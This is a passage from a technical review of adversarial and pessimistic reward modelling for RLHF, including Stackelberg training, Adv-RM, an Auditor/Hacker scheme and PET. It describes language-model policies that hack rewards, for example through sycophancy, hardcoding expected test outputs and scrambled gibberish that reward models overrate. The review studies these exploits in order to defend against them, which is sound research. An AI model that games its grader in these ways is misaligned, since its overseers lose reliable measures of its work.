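For example, suppose the leader starts out equally likely to give two responses, and both weights are 0.1. The follower can't cause any disagreement about the first response. For the second, the follower starts out equally likely to give two alternatives, one of which causes disagreement of 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). At equilibrium, the follower gives that alternative 98% of the time. $Z_F$ is then 27.8 for the second response and 1 for the first, so the leader gives the second only 3.5% of the time.

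The algorithm, Stackelberg Mirror Descent–Ascent (SMIDA), updates both policies at every step, with the follower adapting faster. Each update moves a policy part of the way back to its starting model and then reweights its responses by their current payoffs. Formenti and colleagues prove that after $t$ steps the leader's KL divergence from equilibrium is at most a constant times $(1-\eta_L\tau_L)^t$, where $\eta_L$ is the leader's step size, and that the follower converges faster. The proof is fairly simple because the follower's best reply to a given response doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that response. The follower therefore approaches a fixed target while the leader's estimates of its own payoffs improve.

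This guarantee covers finite games with exact payoffs. The language-model version uses policy gradients and has no such guarantee, and its training was often unstable until the two learning rates were raised gradually.

### More errors found, but at a lower rate per label

The experiments were small. The policies and preference models all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the policies trained on 2,000 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provided judgments in place of humans. On existing comparisons, the average prediction of the five preference models agreed with this judge 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where the models disagreed least with one another, and 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement is therefore a useful but moderate signal of error. Given a random wrong prediction and a random right one, the wrong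 one has the higher disagreement about 67% of the time.

On new prompts, the trained pair of policies produced far more disagreement than the untrained pair. In the table, "high disagreement" means disagreement above the untrained pair's 90th percentile.

| Comparisons | Trained pair | Untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
| High disagreement | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| High disagreement and wrong preference | 9.6% | 4.4% |
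| Wrong preference, at any disagreement | 19.4% | 34.3% |

The trained pair produced more than twice as many high-disagreement errors per comparison generated as the untrained pair. However, labels usually cost more than generated text, and the trained pair's high-disagreement comparisons yielded fewer errors per label. Only 29.7% of them were errors, while the figures in the table imply about 44% for the untrained pair. A developer could therefore find more errors with the same number of labels by generating three or four times as many comparisons from the untrained pair and labelling those with the most disagreement. Even labelling the untrained pair's comparisons at random would do slightly better than labelling the trained pair's high-disagreement ones.

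All errors count equally in this total, but the trained pair may find errors that matter more to an optimised policy. Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models on the errors they found, so it is unclear whether the search leads to a better evaluator. They showed that training the leader as well helps keep the follower on task. On a test of following explicit instructions, the follower met every requirement in 35.1% of prompts, compared with 28.3% when trained against a fixed leader.

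### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement reveals an error only if the models make different mistakes. About half of the trained pair's errors fell below the threshold for high disagreement. The five preference models learned from separate sets of prompts but shared a starting model and a judge.

Adv-RM can steer its opponent away from an error that both reward models share. If $R_2$ also scores answer C at 2, the opponent earns $2-20=-18$ for C and still earns −9 for the good answer A, so it learns to avoid C, the response that a real policy would exploit.

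Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained policies against groups, or *ensembles*, of reward models. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in later training. Some exploits remained because every member made similar errors.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for averages. As the number of independently trained reward models grows, the true utility of a policy optimised against their average approaches that of a policy optimised against their expected score. The difference shrinks as one over the square root of the number of models. Adding models therefore averages out their independent errors but not the bias they share.

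*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences against sycophancy and against gaming code tests (for instance, by hardcoding the expected outputs). The paper's own method trains an opponent, the Hacker, against a classifier, the Auditor, which uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate how likely a response is to be genuine. During policy training, the method multiplies each reward by a power of that estimate. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

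| Training method | Sycophancy | Gamed code tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM did only slightly better than averaging. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that its two reward models shared, since these exploits are fluent text, not gibberish. The Auditor did much better, but it had extra information, because Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of genuine responses against the true measure for each task.

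Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a generator turns correct reasoning steps into incorrect ones, and the reward model learns to detect them. The payoffs depend on whether a step is actually correct, so a mistake can be counted even if every reward model would miss it.

### Preparing for the worst reward that fits the data

A developer can also guard against errors without finding them. Many different rewards fit a limited set of comparisons almost equally well, and *worst-case* or *pessimistic* reward design chooses a policy that does well even under the least favourable of them. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write this as

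$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y_w)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{base}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $y_w$ is a preferred response from the data, and $\eta$ sets the degree of pessimism. The inner minimisation lowers the scores of the policy's responses relative to the preferred ones, as far as the data allow.

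They prove that the maximum and minimum can change places if the set of possible rewards is convex or has a similar property. The reward designer then leads, and the policy's best response has the known closed form. Its penalised reward is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The closed form also gives

$$r(x,y_w)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Subtracting this from $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels $Z$, which leaves

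$$\min_r\;-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_r(y_w\mid x)\big]+\mathcal{L}(r)+\text{constant}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating preferred responses. The same substitution turns the second term into the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization*. A developer can therefore get this protection by adding an imitation term to a standard training method, without searching for the worst reward.

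In an example from Liu and colleagues, the data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred response a to response b. A third response, c, is the worst of the three but never appears in the data. Direct preference optimisation drives b's probability to zero but doesn't determine how the probability is split between a and c, so c could receive half of it. The imitation term moves all the probability to a. It would do the same even if c were excellent, which is a drawback of pessimism.

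Their guarantee is that the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the data cover well, with a gap that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. At $R=5$ this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be very informative without many millions of comparisons.

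Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that adding a KL penalty to worst-case design is too cautious. Their method, PET, starts from a fitted reward model and uses best-of-$n$ as the opponent. At each step it lowers the score of the response that best-of-$n$ picks, relative to a reference response, while still fitting the human comparisons.

PET needs no hypergradient through the opponent because the opponent maximises the score that the designer tries to lower. At the maximum, a small change in the opponent's choice has no first-order effect on that score. This result, the *envelope theorem*, removes the term that made PARL compute-intensive.

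On a dataset of Reddit posts, best-of-$n$ summaries beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 39.2% with the PET reward model. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model trained to anticipate the policy's response can outperform one that is only fitted to data. Xu, Kang and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO and no KL penalty, and it still performed well after moving far from the base policy.

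Later work has looked for simpler ways to be pessimistic. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies, converts each into a reward, and uses the lowest reward for each response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that its penalty on unusual responses is equivalent to worst-case design if the reward is linear in fixed features. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a distribution of possible rewards, which a single formula then converts into the reward for training.

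Worst-case design can protect against an error that a small ensemble shares by accident, as long as some other reward that fits the data scores the response lower. But it can't help if the data themselves support the error. If people consistently overrate flattery, rewards that fit their judgments well will score it too highly as well.

### How closely must the opponent match the policy?

An opponent is most useful when it finds errors that the real policy would otherwise have found. The Adv-RM experiments started the opponent and all the final policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they don't show whether the repair would work for another model family. The starting model can matter a great deal, as it did when Wang, Du and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies on the same proxy.

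The opponent's size may matter less. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the same weak AI grader. At all three sizes, the share of the grader's newly awarded credits that were mistaken rose by about 25 percentage points. A small opponent might therefore show roughly how exploitable a grader is, although the policies may have used different exploits. *SimHack* (2026) uses a simulation of training to predict when reward hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and numbers of sampled responses, but it aims to compare the risks of training plans, not to reproduce every detail of a run.

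The kind of search seems to matter more. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked reward models and search engines' ranking models with typing errors, word swaps and irrelevant sentences. Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others. Training against several kinds could protect a model from a given attack better than training against that attack alone, and it also reduced reward hacking in RLHF.

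A fluent opponent may also miss the reward model's errors on entire kinds of text, such as gibberish. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used a fixed random permutation to scramble a policy's tokens before the reward model scored them. Before reinforcement learning, 1.1% of the scrambled responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts, and afterward all of them did. An opponent with a strong KL penalty would probably never write such text. A policy under the same penalty probably wouldn't either, but one with a weaker penalty or a longer training run might get closer to it.

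Best-of-$n$ opponents have a related limit, because they always sample from the base policy. If an exploit has a base probability of one in a million, an opponent that draws 64 responses will sample it on about one prompt in 16,000. A policy in training can reach the exploit gradually if partial versions also raise the score. PET's results with PPO suggest that this limit wasn't a serious problem for short summaries, but longer tasks leave more room for exploits that develop in stages.

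Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during policy training because they expect an ordinary policy to be easier to catch than a Hacker trained to evade detection. That is plausible when the two start from the same model, as theirs did. But the Hacker's reward for evasion can lead it to different exploits, so even a stronger Hacker may miss some that the policy finds. If people judging the policy's answers during training find exploits that the opponent missed, the next opponent should start from that policy.
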